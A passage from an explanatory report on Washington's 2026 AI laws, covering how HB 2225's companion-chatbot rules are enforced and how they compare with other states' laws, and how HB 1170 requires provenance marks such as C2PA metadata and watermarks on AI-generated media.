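Some violations of HB 2225, such as never giving the timed notices or never publishing a crisis protocol, are easy to prove for a whole class because they affect every user in the same way. But they are hard to connect to anyone's spending. Manipulation is easier to connect to spending, but each user has had different conversations, and a court may decide it has to examine them one by one.

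A scripted message would avoid both problems. If an app showed the same tearful appeal to every known minor who tried to cancel a paid plan, the class could consist of those who then renewed. Subscribers could also argue that false safety claims let the company charge everyone more. Montes lost on a version of this argument because she had conceded that the leggings were worth about $6. Gordon McCloud rejected it on those facts, so a subscriber with evidence that the price was inflated might still succeed.

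Operators can also try to prevent class actions through their terms of service. Many consumer apps require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. A court might not hold a minor to such a term, but the parent who pays for the subscription has usually agreed to it.

### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general has a much easier case to prove. Gordon McCloud notes that the state doesn't have to prove injury or causation when it enforces the CPA, so the attorney general could sue the operator of a free chatbot even if no user had lost money. The state can ask a court to stop the violations and order the company to return money to customers.

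The attorney general can also seek civil penalties. *RCW 19.86.140* allows up to $7,500 for each violation, a limit that legislators raised in 2021 for the first time since 1970. It adds an "enhanced penalty" of $5,000 for unlawful practices that target or affect people based on characteristics such as age, which could include breaches of the rules for minors. A company that disobeys a court order to stop faces a penalty of up to $125,000.

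The total depends on how a court counts violations, which HB 2225 doesn't specify. For example, an operator might fail to give eight notices to each of 1,000 users it knows are minors.

| How the court counts | Violations | Maximum at $7,500 each | Maximum with $5,000 more for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation per child | 1,000 | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |
| One violation per missed notice | 8,000 | $60 million | $100 million |

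These are upper limits, and a judge could set a far smaller sum. The statute also doesn't specify whether the extra $5,000 applies to each violation or once to the whole practice. Even so, the lowest figure in the table is more than 10,000 times the $720 that one family could win.

The attorney general has published little about how the office will use these powers. On April 24, a month after Ferguson signed HB 2225, the state's AI Task Force, which the office ran, adopted a recommendation to regulate companion chatbots. The recommendation appeared in the task force's final report in July (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 2026). On November 28, five weeks before the law takes effect, the office's AI page listed the task force's reports and research but no guidance on complying with the law, including what "relationship" or "knows" means.

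The office is setting up a Tech Policy Team under Yuki Ishizuka, its technology policy manager. Ishizuka told GeekWire that the team would look at emerging technologies and bring in outside expertise, which sounds more like preparing new policy than bringing cases.

### The dispute over private suits

The Washington Liability Reform Coalition, which campaigns for limits on civil lawsuits, asked Ferguson to veto part of the bill. In a letter quoted by Axios, the coalition argued that companies honestly trying to follow the law might not know what it required if private lawsuits, rather than agency rules or coordinated enforcement, set the standards.

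The concern is reasonable for a phrase like "excessive praise". A company can't know in advance how a court will interpret it, and two judges may interpret it differently. The attorney general could at least choose a clear case first and apply the same reading to every company. Private lawyers have no duty to coordinate, and the chance of a fee award may encourage them to test doubtful readings.

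But a veto wouldn't have produced the agency rules the coalition preferred, because HB 2225 doesn't authorise any agency to write them. It also couldn't have removed only the provision for private suits. Washington's governor can veto whole sections of an ordinary bill but not individual words, and a single section provides for enforcement by both the attorney general and private plaintiffs. Without that section, the attorney general would have had to prove in each case that breaking HB 2225 was unfair or deceptive. Representative Barnard's failed committee amendment, which would have let only the attorney general sue, suited the coalition's purpose better.

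Supporters of private suits doubted that the state could enforce the law alone. Pincus told legislators that many chatbot companies would ignore the law if they thought they could get away with it. He considered private suits especially important because of "fiscal constraints" on the attorney general's office, and wrote that Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, had also stressed their importance. Calo compared the attorney general's attention to the Eye of Sauron, the searching eye in *The Lord of the Rings*, and thought it would probably fall on Meta but not on a small start-up.

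If he is right, private suits matter most against small operators, which may also have the weakest safeguards. But those operators tend to have fewer paying customers and less money to pay an award. The injury requirement weakens both sides' arguments because it blocks many of the suits the coalition feared and much of the enforcement Pincus wanted.

### The experience of the My Health My Data Act

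Pinto and Nalaschi write that the enforcement section of HB 2225 mirrors the one in an earlier Washington law, the My Health My Data Act, which covers health privacy. Many lawyers expected that act to lead to a large number of lawsuits, but Pinto and Nalaschi wrote in March 2026 that the lawsuits had "yet to materialize".

The main provisions of Washington's My Health My Data Act took effect on March 31, 2024. According to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025), a Washington resident filed the first suit under the act on February 10, 2025, suing Amazon on behalf of herself and others. Harris and Taylor explain that she accused the company of collecting location data through software built into more than 10,000 mobile apps. Such data can reveal a visit to a cancer clinic. She hadn't paid Amazon for the tracking, so she had to claim another kind of financial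 loss, and she argued that the company had reduced the value of her personal data and increased her risk of identity theft.

Customers of Uncle Ike's, a cannabis retailer, made a similar argument in a later case. They alleged that the shop had shared details of their medical marijuana appointments and purchases with Google and others. They also argued that they hadn't received the full value of the services they paid for, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* (2025). In November 2025, the law firm thought it was unclear whether the court would accept these as injuries, and it expected the answer to shape private enforcement of the act.

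An earlier privacy case suggests that judges may be sceptical. In 2024 a federal court dismissed a patient's CPA claim about data from Overlake hospital's website because she hadn't adequately alleged an injury to her business or property (Inside Class Actions, *Washington Federal Court Dismisses Privacy Claims Involving Hospital Website*, 2024). The judge let her revise the claim. *Montes* has since made it harder to argue a vague loss of value.

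HB 2225 could produce more lawsuits than the health privacy act because many companion apps charge a monthly fee, and a bank statement is better evidence of a loss than an estimate of what someone's location data is worth. Users of free chatbots, much like the woman who sued Amazon, would have to put a dollar value on something they never sold or leave enforcement to the attorney general.

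## How does it compare with the laws of California, New York, Oregon and other states?

HB 2225 requires more frequent notices than the laws of California, New York and Oregon, and it has a longer list of manipulative techniques. Oregon's law requires more than HB 2225 when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Oregon and California also let an injured user claim at least $1,000 for each violation. A second California law, signed in September 2026, does far more for children than HB 2225.

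### The order of the laws

New York enacted the first of these laws. AGORA's archived copy, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), dates its enactment to May 9, 2025, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives its effective date as November 5. California followed with SB 243 on October 13. *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe, 2025) called SB 243 the first federal or state law on companion chatbots, but New York had enacted its law five months earlier. Washington's law came almost a year after New York's, so it was not the first of its kind.

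Oregon's legislature passed SB 1546 on March 5, 2026, six days before Washington's final vote on HB 2225. But Washington's Governor Ferguson signed first, on March 24, and Oregon's governor signed on March 31, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states with chatbot laws in June. By September 1, Tobey and colleagues counted twelve, adding Hawaii. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The number of states could grow quickly, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

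### The four laws side by side

The table compares the text of HB 2225 with California's SB 243, article 47 of New York's General Business Law and Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). It shows SB 243 as California enacted it in 2025, before a later law changed its rules on minors.

| | Washington HB 2225 | California SB 243 | New York article 47 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Gives adaptive, human-like responses and is able to sustain a relationship | Similar, but must also be capable of meeting a user's social needs | Designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Almost the same as New York |
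| Notice to adults | At the start and every three hours | Only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person; no set interval | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would believe it was human; no set interval |
| Notice to minors | At the start and every hour | A disclosure, then a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break | Same as for adults | Same as California |
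| Claiming to be human | Reasonable measures to prevent it with any user | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent it with minors |
| Trigger for minors' rules | Operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows | No separate rules | Operator knows or has reason to believe |
| Sexual content with minors | Explicit content and suggestive dialogue | Explicit images, and telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct | No rule | Similar to California, plus innuendo |
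| Manipulation of minors | Open-ended list of eight techniques | No rule | No rule | Rewards meant to maximise use, guilt or distress at a goodbye, simulated dependence or romance |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable detection methods, including for eating disorders, and a referral | Measures against suicide and self-harm content, and a referral | Reasonable efforts to detect, and a referral | Evidence-based detection, a link to 988, and clinically based follow-up |
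| Reporting | Publish the protocol and a yearly referral count | Publish the protocol; report the count to the state from July 1, 2027 | None | Publish the protocol and a yearly count by December 31 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general and people with a financial loss | Injured people | Attorney general | Injured people |
| Remedy | Actual loss, possibly tripled, and legal fees; state penalties of up to $7,500 per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day | Same as California, though fees are up to the court |
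| In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |

BakerHostetler wrote after the signing that HB 2225 created the strongest protections for both minors and the general population. That judgement was fair for the rules on notices and manipulation, but it is harder to defend for crisis response, what triggers an operator's duty to protect a teenager, or what an injured family can win in court.

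### Which chatbots each state covers

Washington's legislators took most of their definition of a companion chatbot from California but left out the phrase about "social needs". The omission matters most for assistants with a memory, because remembering a user's deadlines may be enough to sustain a relationship but doesn't obviously meet a social need. California's phrase therefore helps to settle whether such an assistant counts as a companion chatbot, which HB 2225 leaves to the courts.

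The practical difference may be small, though, because California's test also concerns what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker intended. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's test to cover some general-purpose chatbots because a user can prompt them to be sociable.

New York and Oregon are more lenient. Both laws cover only systems "designed to simulate" a relationship, and both require all three features in the table, much as the first draft of HB 2225 did. An assistant that never asks an unprompted question about feelings probably falls outside both laws. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could therefore use its advertising as a defence in New York, but not in Washington.

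The laws also differ in what they exclude. A cosmetics company's bot that remembers a customer's bad date and offers sympathy may lose its exclusion in Washington. California's exclusion has no emotional test, so the company would only need to show that customers use the bot solely for customer service. Oregon excludes stand-alone smart speakers without conditions, even if they remember details about a household and chat about its problems.

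### What a chatbot may claim to be

Suppose a 40-year-old asks a companion chatbot whether it is a real person, and it says yes. In Washington, that answer could be evidence that the operator hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The California, New York and Oregon laws don't directly prohibit the answer when the user is an adult. In California and Oregon, it might help show that a reasonable person would be misled, which would require the operator to give notice that the chatbot isn't human. But an operator that had already given that notice would have met its duty, even if the chatbot kept contradicting it.

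Connecticut also protects adults from such claims. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has the same rule for users of every age, in nearly the same words, and that part of the act takes effect on the same day as HB 2225.

### When a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts

HB 2225 requires a referral but sets no procedure for what follows. Oregon's law requires the operator to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot will intervene further if the user continues to express thoughts of suicide or self-harm after a referral.

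Oregon's rule addresses part of the problem that Nepal and colleagues found when their scripted users turned down help. A chatbot that gives a hotline number once and then continues as before would be hard to defend if the user wrote again about wanting to die. But the rule doesn't clearly apply to a user who only declines the referral and changes the subject.

Oregon doesn't specify which clinical practices count either. Connecticut uses similar terms, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut's act doesn't define them, so companies may not know which tools or clinical advice are good enough. Still, a clinician could testify about whether a follow-up was sound, but a Washington court would first have to decide whether HB 2225 required any follow-up at all.

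Washington is stricter in one respect, since none of the other three laws mentions eating disorders.

### Who can make a company pay

A family in Washington can sue under HB 2225 only if it has lost money. California and Oregon require an "injury in fact", which can include other kinds of harm, and they set a minimum award so that plaintiffs don't have to prove how much the harm was worth. For example, if an Oregon operator failed to give ten required reminders to a user it knew was a minor, and a court accepted that each failure had injured her, she could claim $1,000 for each, or $10,000 in total, while under Washington's law she would get nothing unless she had also lost money.

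Users cannot sue under New York's law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund rather than to the people harmed. If a court treated missing notices as one continuing violation, an operator that gave none for 28 days could owe at most $420,000, whether it had 500 users or five million. That amount would ruin a start-up but hardly affect Google. Washington's penalties, by contrast, can grow with the number of users affected.

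### Adam's Law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but replaces the rules for users the operator knows are minors. Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children.

According to Eichen and Leong, the age check will rely on a separate California law that requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens the app, it requests that information and receives an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). The developer is then deemed to know the user's age range. Where this signal can't establish age, as when someone uses a web browser, the operator must meet a standard from California's social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under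 that law would allow facial age estimation and government ID, but not a user's own statement of age.

The 15-year-old in Tacoma who entered a false birth date would be better protected in California if her phone had her real age on record. If she had also entered a false age on her phone, the app would receive that false age.

California's Adam's Law lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children (CalMatters, 2026). Several resemble Washington's eight techniques, but the wording is often easier to apply. Washington's item on praise depends on what the praise was designed to do, while California's covers praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", which a tester could judge from the chat. California's rule against discouraging breaks also omits the word "designed", and its list covers encouraging any reliance on the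 chatbot for emotional support, while Washington's refers to "exclusive" reliance. Other items, such as claiming to be conscious or trying to diagnose a child, have no equivalent in HB 2225.

The default settings would change a companion app more than any of these rules would. For a child, the operator must switch off push notifications and long-term memory, though some exceptions for memory apply from age 16. It must also limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

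Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children must also assess the risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce those it finds. If the operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to their own life, it must go beyond a referral and either notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which would spare most small companion apps until then.

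Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. HB 2225 leaves open how to count violations. Adam's Law also lets a child who suffers actual harm sue over most of the safeguards. That harm can include serious emotional distress, for which a Washington family can't claim under HB 2225, but purely financial harm must exceed $1,000. A 13-year-old who spent $15 on a virtual gift to keep her chatbot companion could therefore sue in Washington but not under Adam's Law.

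California's switch from SB 243 to Adam's Law seems to leave a gap. Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its text immediately deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. On a literal reading, California will have no break-reminder requirement and no companion-chatbot rule on sexual content for minors during the first six months that HB 2225 is in effect. The requirements for a crisis protocol and for a notice when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human will remain in force.

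### Connecticut and Colorado

Connecticut's act became law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. The act defines a companion in almost the same words as Washington's, but it specifies several points that HB 2225 leaves open.

- A label that stays visible throughout the conversation counts as notice.
- An operator that uses timed notices needs to give the opening one only once in any 24 hours, so a new chat window doesn't require another.
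- A company that supplies a model to someone else's app is outside the definition to the extent that it doesn't alone decide how the app uses the model.
- A shop's service bot keeps its exclusion, however warm its manner, if people use it only for business purposes and the shop doesn't market it as a companion.

Like California and Oregon, Connecticut requires a notice only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. When a notice is required, timed notices must be hourly for users under 18, even if the operator doesn't know their age. An operator unsure of its users' ages would be safest giving everyone an hourly notice or a permanent label. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

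Lawyers have described Connecticut's protection for minors as unusually strict. DLA Piper (2026) reported on May 7 that companies could not offer a companion to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot was capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Users can get most language models to say almost anything, so this test could have come close to banning companions for minors.

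Tobey and colleagues repeated that account in September, but the enacted section on minors opens with a different test. An operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the harmful behaviour. This test is much easier to satisfy, especially if the industry's standards are low. Tobey and colleagues also group Connecticut with states whose laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which doesn't match the enacted definition either.

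Colorado's law covers any publicly accessible AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. It has no relationship test, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that its assistant isn't a companion. The governor signed it on May 29 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

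Operators in Colorado must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of anyone who has or opens an account. This removes the advantage that HB 2225 gives to a company that avoids learning its users' ages. The state's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, and Eichen and Leong think largely the same methods will satisfy both Colorado and California. Georgia also requires age estimation, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features, according to Tobey and colleagues.

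Colorado also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. Washington dropped a medical-advice warning that would have addressed part of the same problem. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) budgeted no extra money or staff for the law's first two financial years, so the state will have to enforce it with existing resources.

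### One app in four states

Suppose a company offers the same companion app in Seattle, Portland, Los Angeles and New York City. Its character plays a devoted friend or partner, remembers past chats and asks unprompted how the user feels, so all four states' laws cover it. One day in February 2027, a 16-year-old in each city who has given the app their true birth date chats without a break from 4:00 to 8:30 pm.

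The app must give the Seattle teenager five notices, at 4:00 and then every hour until 8:00. It must give the Portland teenager two, at 4:00 and 7:00, and the second must also suggest a break. New York requires notices at the same two times but doesn't require them to mention a break. Because of the gap between the two California laws, the app must notify the Los Angeles teenager only if the character would mislead a reasonable person. By August, it will have to end that teenager's session at 5:00 unless a parent has changed the settings.

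The next table shows which of the four states is strictest in February, and what the company could do everywhere to comply.

| Point | Strictest state | One design for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Notices to known minors | Washington on frequency, Oregon on content | A notice every hour, with a break suggested at least every third time |
| Notices to adults | Washington | A notice at the start of every interaction and every three hours |
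| Claiming to be human | Washington | The character never claims it to anyone |
| Spotting minors | Oregon for individual users, Washington for products aimed at minors | Act on strong hints about age, not only on birth dates |
| Manipulation of minors | Washington on most techniques, Oregon on rewards | Follow both lists |
| Detecting a crisis | Oregon on method, Washington on eating disorders | Evidence-based detection that includes eating disorders |
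| After the first referral | Oregon | Follow-up designed with clinicians |
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | California, the only state of the four to require it | Show the warning to everyone |

The states' different tests for identifying minors matter most when a user gives a false birth date. If a 16-year-old who claimed to be 21 mentions a tenth-grade chemistry test, the operator arguably has reason to believe that she is a minor under Oregon's law, but could argue under Washington's that it still doesn't know.

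Oregon's rule on rewards covers app features that Washington's list covers only if a court reads it broadly. A clear example is a slot-machine game that gives a teenager prizes for coming back, as long as the game is meant to keep her using the app.

None of these four laws forbids what another requires, so the company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. But it can't use one document for all its reporting, because California's report may contain only the items that SB 243 lists. If the company's public report in Washington also included false-alarm rates or a breakdown by age, it would have to remove them before sending the report to California.

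In Washington, a companion chatbot app that isn't directed to minors can accept a user's stated birth date without verifying it and offer romance to anyone it doesn't know is a minor. Starting July 1, 2027, California will require the app to determine users' ages or take measures against simulated romance with all users. An app that offers romance without checking ages will then violate California's law even if it complies with Washington's.

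The company could run different versions in different states or check ages everywhere. If it checked ages everywhere, it would learn the real ages of many teenagers in Washington and would then owe them HB 2225's protections. California's law could therefore do more for a Washington teenager who gave a false birth date than Washington's own law does.

### Who drafts the bills

Legislators openly borrow from one another, as shown by the wording California, Washington and Connecticut share. Companies also supply text; NPR reported in September 2026 that Google was drafting AI chatbot laws around the country. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* covers similar bills, including ones in Hawaii and Arizona, that worried safety advocates. The similarity doesn't by itself prove who wrote them, since legislators in one state could have copied another state's bill.

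The advocates objected to the conditions that had to be met before the protections for children applied. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's limited its disclosure rules to minors who held an account. A company could suspect that someone using a free chatbot without an account was 13 and still have no extra duties to that child. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition called this a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also criticised these provisions, but on different grounds.

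HB 2225 shares part of this weakness, but its protections don't require a minor to have an account, and they cover every user of a chatbot directed to minors. Its enforcement also doesn't depend entirely on the attorney general. Transformer quotes a warning that in many states the attorney general "frequently has to ask for money". Private suits could ease that problem in Washington, at least for users who have paid for something.

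## What does HB 1170, signed the same day, require of AI-generated media?

HB 1170 requires the makers of widely used image, audio and video generators to include provenance data, a record of origin, in the files those generators produce. It doesn't require a visible label or a tool for checking files. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, a month after HB 2225.

HB 1170 covers only large providers and applies to the media files their AI generates. HB 2225 regulates chatbot conversations, whatever the operator's size. A companion app with 50,000 users must therefore tell a user that his virtual girlfriend isn't human, but HB 1170 doesn't require it to mark the selfies of her that it generates for him.

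### Who must mark which files

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has over 1,000,000 monthly users and is available to consumers in Washington for personal use. It applies to images, audio and video but not to text, so an AI-written news article does not need a mark.

The enacted threshold doesn't specify where the users must live. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) describes a committee amendment that would have counted only users within Washington. Summit Law Group's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* says a company with several products might have to combine their user counts.

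Providers must mark files that their systems create or "materially alter". Cropping, resizing, filters and colour changes don't normally count. Small edits that change the meaning are harder to classify. Using AI to change the date on a photographed contract, for example, alters the contract's meaning but very little of the image's data. The law defines a material alteration by how much the data changes, and a minor one partly by whether the meaning stays the same, so this edit fits neither definition well.

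The law exempts governments, systems used only for upscaling, noise reduction or compression, and products that provide only video games or "interactive experiences". A court would be unlikely to apply the last exemption to image generators, even though they are interactive in the ordinary sense, because the law's example is online shopping and the broader reading would exempt most of the products the law targets.

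The exemption for business-to-business sales and licensing probably matters more. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the developer version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added neither a visible watermark nor provenance metadata. A small app built on such a model could generate unmarked videos without anyone breaking HB 1170, because the sale of the model is exempt and the app company didn't produce the model.

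### What "reasonable" means here

A provider must include provenance data, but only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". The data must let a user assess whether the provider's system made or materially altered the file. The provider must also use commercially and technically reasonable methods to make the data difficult to remove.

"Technically" excuses a provider from doing what no available method can do, and "commercially" lets it argue that a method costs too much. Neither excuse is strong for ordinary images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Another large company would therefore struggle to show that marking was impractical. The excuses are more plausible for a model that people download and run on their own computers, where they can switch the marking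 off.

Providers can meet the second duty, making the data difficult to remove, by using a commonly supported standard for watermarks or metadata. This is enough even if the data is easy to remove.

In February, a Senate committee removed the bill's requirement that companies offer tools to detect AI-modified content, although Axios reported that companies must offer them. A provider may still need to make some tool available in practice if its only mark is an invisible watermark that nobody outside the company can read, because that mark alone doesn't let users assess anything.

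The mark doesn't have to identify the person who made the file, so someone who finds a fake video of herself might learn which company's system produced it, but not who typed the prompt. HB 1170 doesn't ban such videos, though a separate 2026 Washington law lets people sue over unauthorised AI uses of their voice or image.

Only the attorney general can enforce the marking rules, under the Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. The Senate report mentions a cap of $100,000 per provider that isn't in the enacted text. Like HB 2225, the law doesn't specify how to count violations, so it's unclear whether each unmarked file would be a separate violation.

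### How the marks work

The standard that HB 1170 names comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. It uses metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the picture. An image generator that follows the standard does four things:

1. It writes a short record, for example that an OpenAI system generated the image.
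2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. It stores the signed record in the file.

A program that later opens the file can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the image since the generator signed it. Anyone can delete this metadata, so it is "tamperproof", as The Washington Post calls it, only in the sense that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed.

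An invisible watermark is harder to delete because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID adds one after the image is finished. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another, the decoder, checks for the pattern. The watermark can also carry a short message, such as a code for the model that made the image.

Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID at Google DeepMind, compared the version they offer to partners with rival watermarks. They set each decoder to wrongly detect a mark in 0.1% of unmarked images, then tested it on marked images that had been through a range of common edits. SynthID missed the fewest marked images, though the company was testing its own product. At that 0.1% rate, a platform that checked ten million genuine photos would wrongly flag about 10,000. The researchers wrote that perfect security against deliberate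 attacks is impossible, and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Public tools can now read some of these marks. OpenAI has a page where anyone can upload an image or audio file to check for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks from its own products. In October 2026 Google opened a similar detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google's tool covers marks from four companies and points out that a clean result doesn't prove a person made the file.

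Other detectors look for visual signs of AI instead of a mark. The Washington Post describes them as unreliable, and even a correct result wouldn't identify the system that made the file.

### What happens to one photo

Suppose someone in Yakima asks ChatGPT for a realistic photo of a local bridge collapsing, and the file carries both kinds of mark. He crops the image, takes a screenshot of it and posts the screenshot on social media.

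| Step | Signed C2PA metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Present | Present |
| Crop | Survives if the editing program supports C2PA; otherwise lost or no longer valid | Should survive |
| Screenshot | Lost, because the phone creates a new file | Should survive |
| Upload | Already gone, and many platforms would have removed it anyway | Should survive compression |

The right-hand column reflects the watermark's purpose. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a mark that is meant to remain detectable after cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. But a crop that kept only a small corner of the bridge might leave too little of the pattern to detect.

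The metadata can disappear with even less effort. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported that just saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it removed the metadata that many platforms use for labelling.

When the picture reaches a woman in Seattle, only the watermark is likely to remain, and she can't see it. She will get a warning if the platform looks for SynthID and displays what it finds. Otherwise she has to suspect the picture, save a copy and upload it to the right detector. HB 1170 regulates only the first row of the table and places no duties on the man who cropped the picture, the maker of his phone or the platform.

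### What platforms do with the marks

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with intact C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

Indicator ran larger tests in October 2025 and March 2026. In the first, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). It repeated the test with more than 200 files in the second.

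| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the remaining failures began with the tools that generated the media. Meta didn't seem to be adding C2PA metadata to images and videos from its meta.ai site, though it helps run the coalition behind the standard.

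By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the content made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), a report by the news industry standards body IPTC. Marking content at the source therefore helps when a platform reads the marks. HB 1170 could fix failures like Meta's, but it can't make Instagram display a label.

### California's stricter version

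Supporters told Washington legislators that HB 1170 was modelled on California's AI Transparency Act, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). California passed that act in 2024, and its first requirements took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). California substantially amended the act on September 30, six months after Ferguson signed HB 1170. The table compares HB 1170 with California's amended text, as published by CalMatters.

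| | Washington HB 1170 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Over 1,000,000 monthly users | Any size |
| Content of the hidden mark | Enough to assess whether the provider's system made or altered the file | Also the provider's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier |
| When a provider is excused | Marking isn't commercially and technically reasonable | Marking isn't technically feasible |
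| Durability | Reasonable methods; a common standard is enough | Permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove" |
| Free checking tool | Not required | Required |
| Visible label | Not required | Not required |
| Large platforms | No duties | Must detect and show marks, and not knowingly remove them, from January 1, 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |
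| Penalty | Up to $7,500 per violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |

Opponents of HB 1170 had warned that California was already reconsidering its law. California did amend it, but mostly made it stricter. It dropped the million-user threshold and cut the exemption for interactive experiences, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It mainly relaxed the law by no longer requiring providers to offer users the option of a visible label.

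A second California law signed that day, AB 2713, revised the rules for platforms. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes new protections that prohibit deleting a digital watermark, but the text of AB 2713 on CalMatters restricts only large online platforms, and only as far as is technically feasible. The law doesn't stop an ordinary user from taking a screenshot, and it covers only marks that follow widely adopted standards.

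Nearly every company that HB 1170 covers also offers its system in California, so it should already be marking its files by February 2027. European rules on marking AI content, which took effect in August, give companies another reason to do so, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). HB 1170 will therefore probably change few files. Its main practical effects are that Washington's attorney general can act without waiting for California's, and that companies would still have to mark their files if California repealed its law.

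### Can marks that come off still help?

Ferguson argued that people need to "know what is human-made and what is machine-generated", and that disclosure protects them from deception. Supporters, including the Transparency Coalition, told senators that workers could lose their jobs over a fake before they had a chance to respond. A watermark that survives could help a worker prove that a video was fake.

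The case for legislation is that companies' promises have worked poorly. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that its results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

Opponents, including the Washington Technology Industry Association and the Association of Washington Business, objected that people can remove or manipulate watermarks, so the law would give users a false sense of security. The technology association testified for the bill a week after opposing it in the Senate, once a committee had removed the checking tool and limited the duties to what was reasonable. Its change of position suggests that the final text requires little of companies that already mark their files.

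The objection that labels create a false sense of security is strongest for deliberate deception. A fraudster can choose a generator that adds no marks, such as a downloaded model or a service too small for HB 1170 to cover. If people come to expect labels on AI images, an unlabelled fake may look more convincing.

But many misleading images come from people who aren't hiding anything. The man in Yakima may have meant his bridge image as a joke, and the strangers who share it may think it is real. In cases like his, nobody has tried to remove the marks, so they are useful if the platform checks for a watermark as well as metadata.

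### Government chatbots

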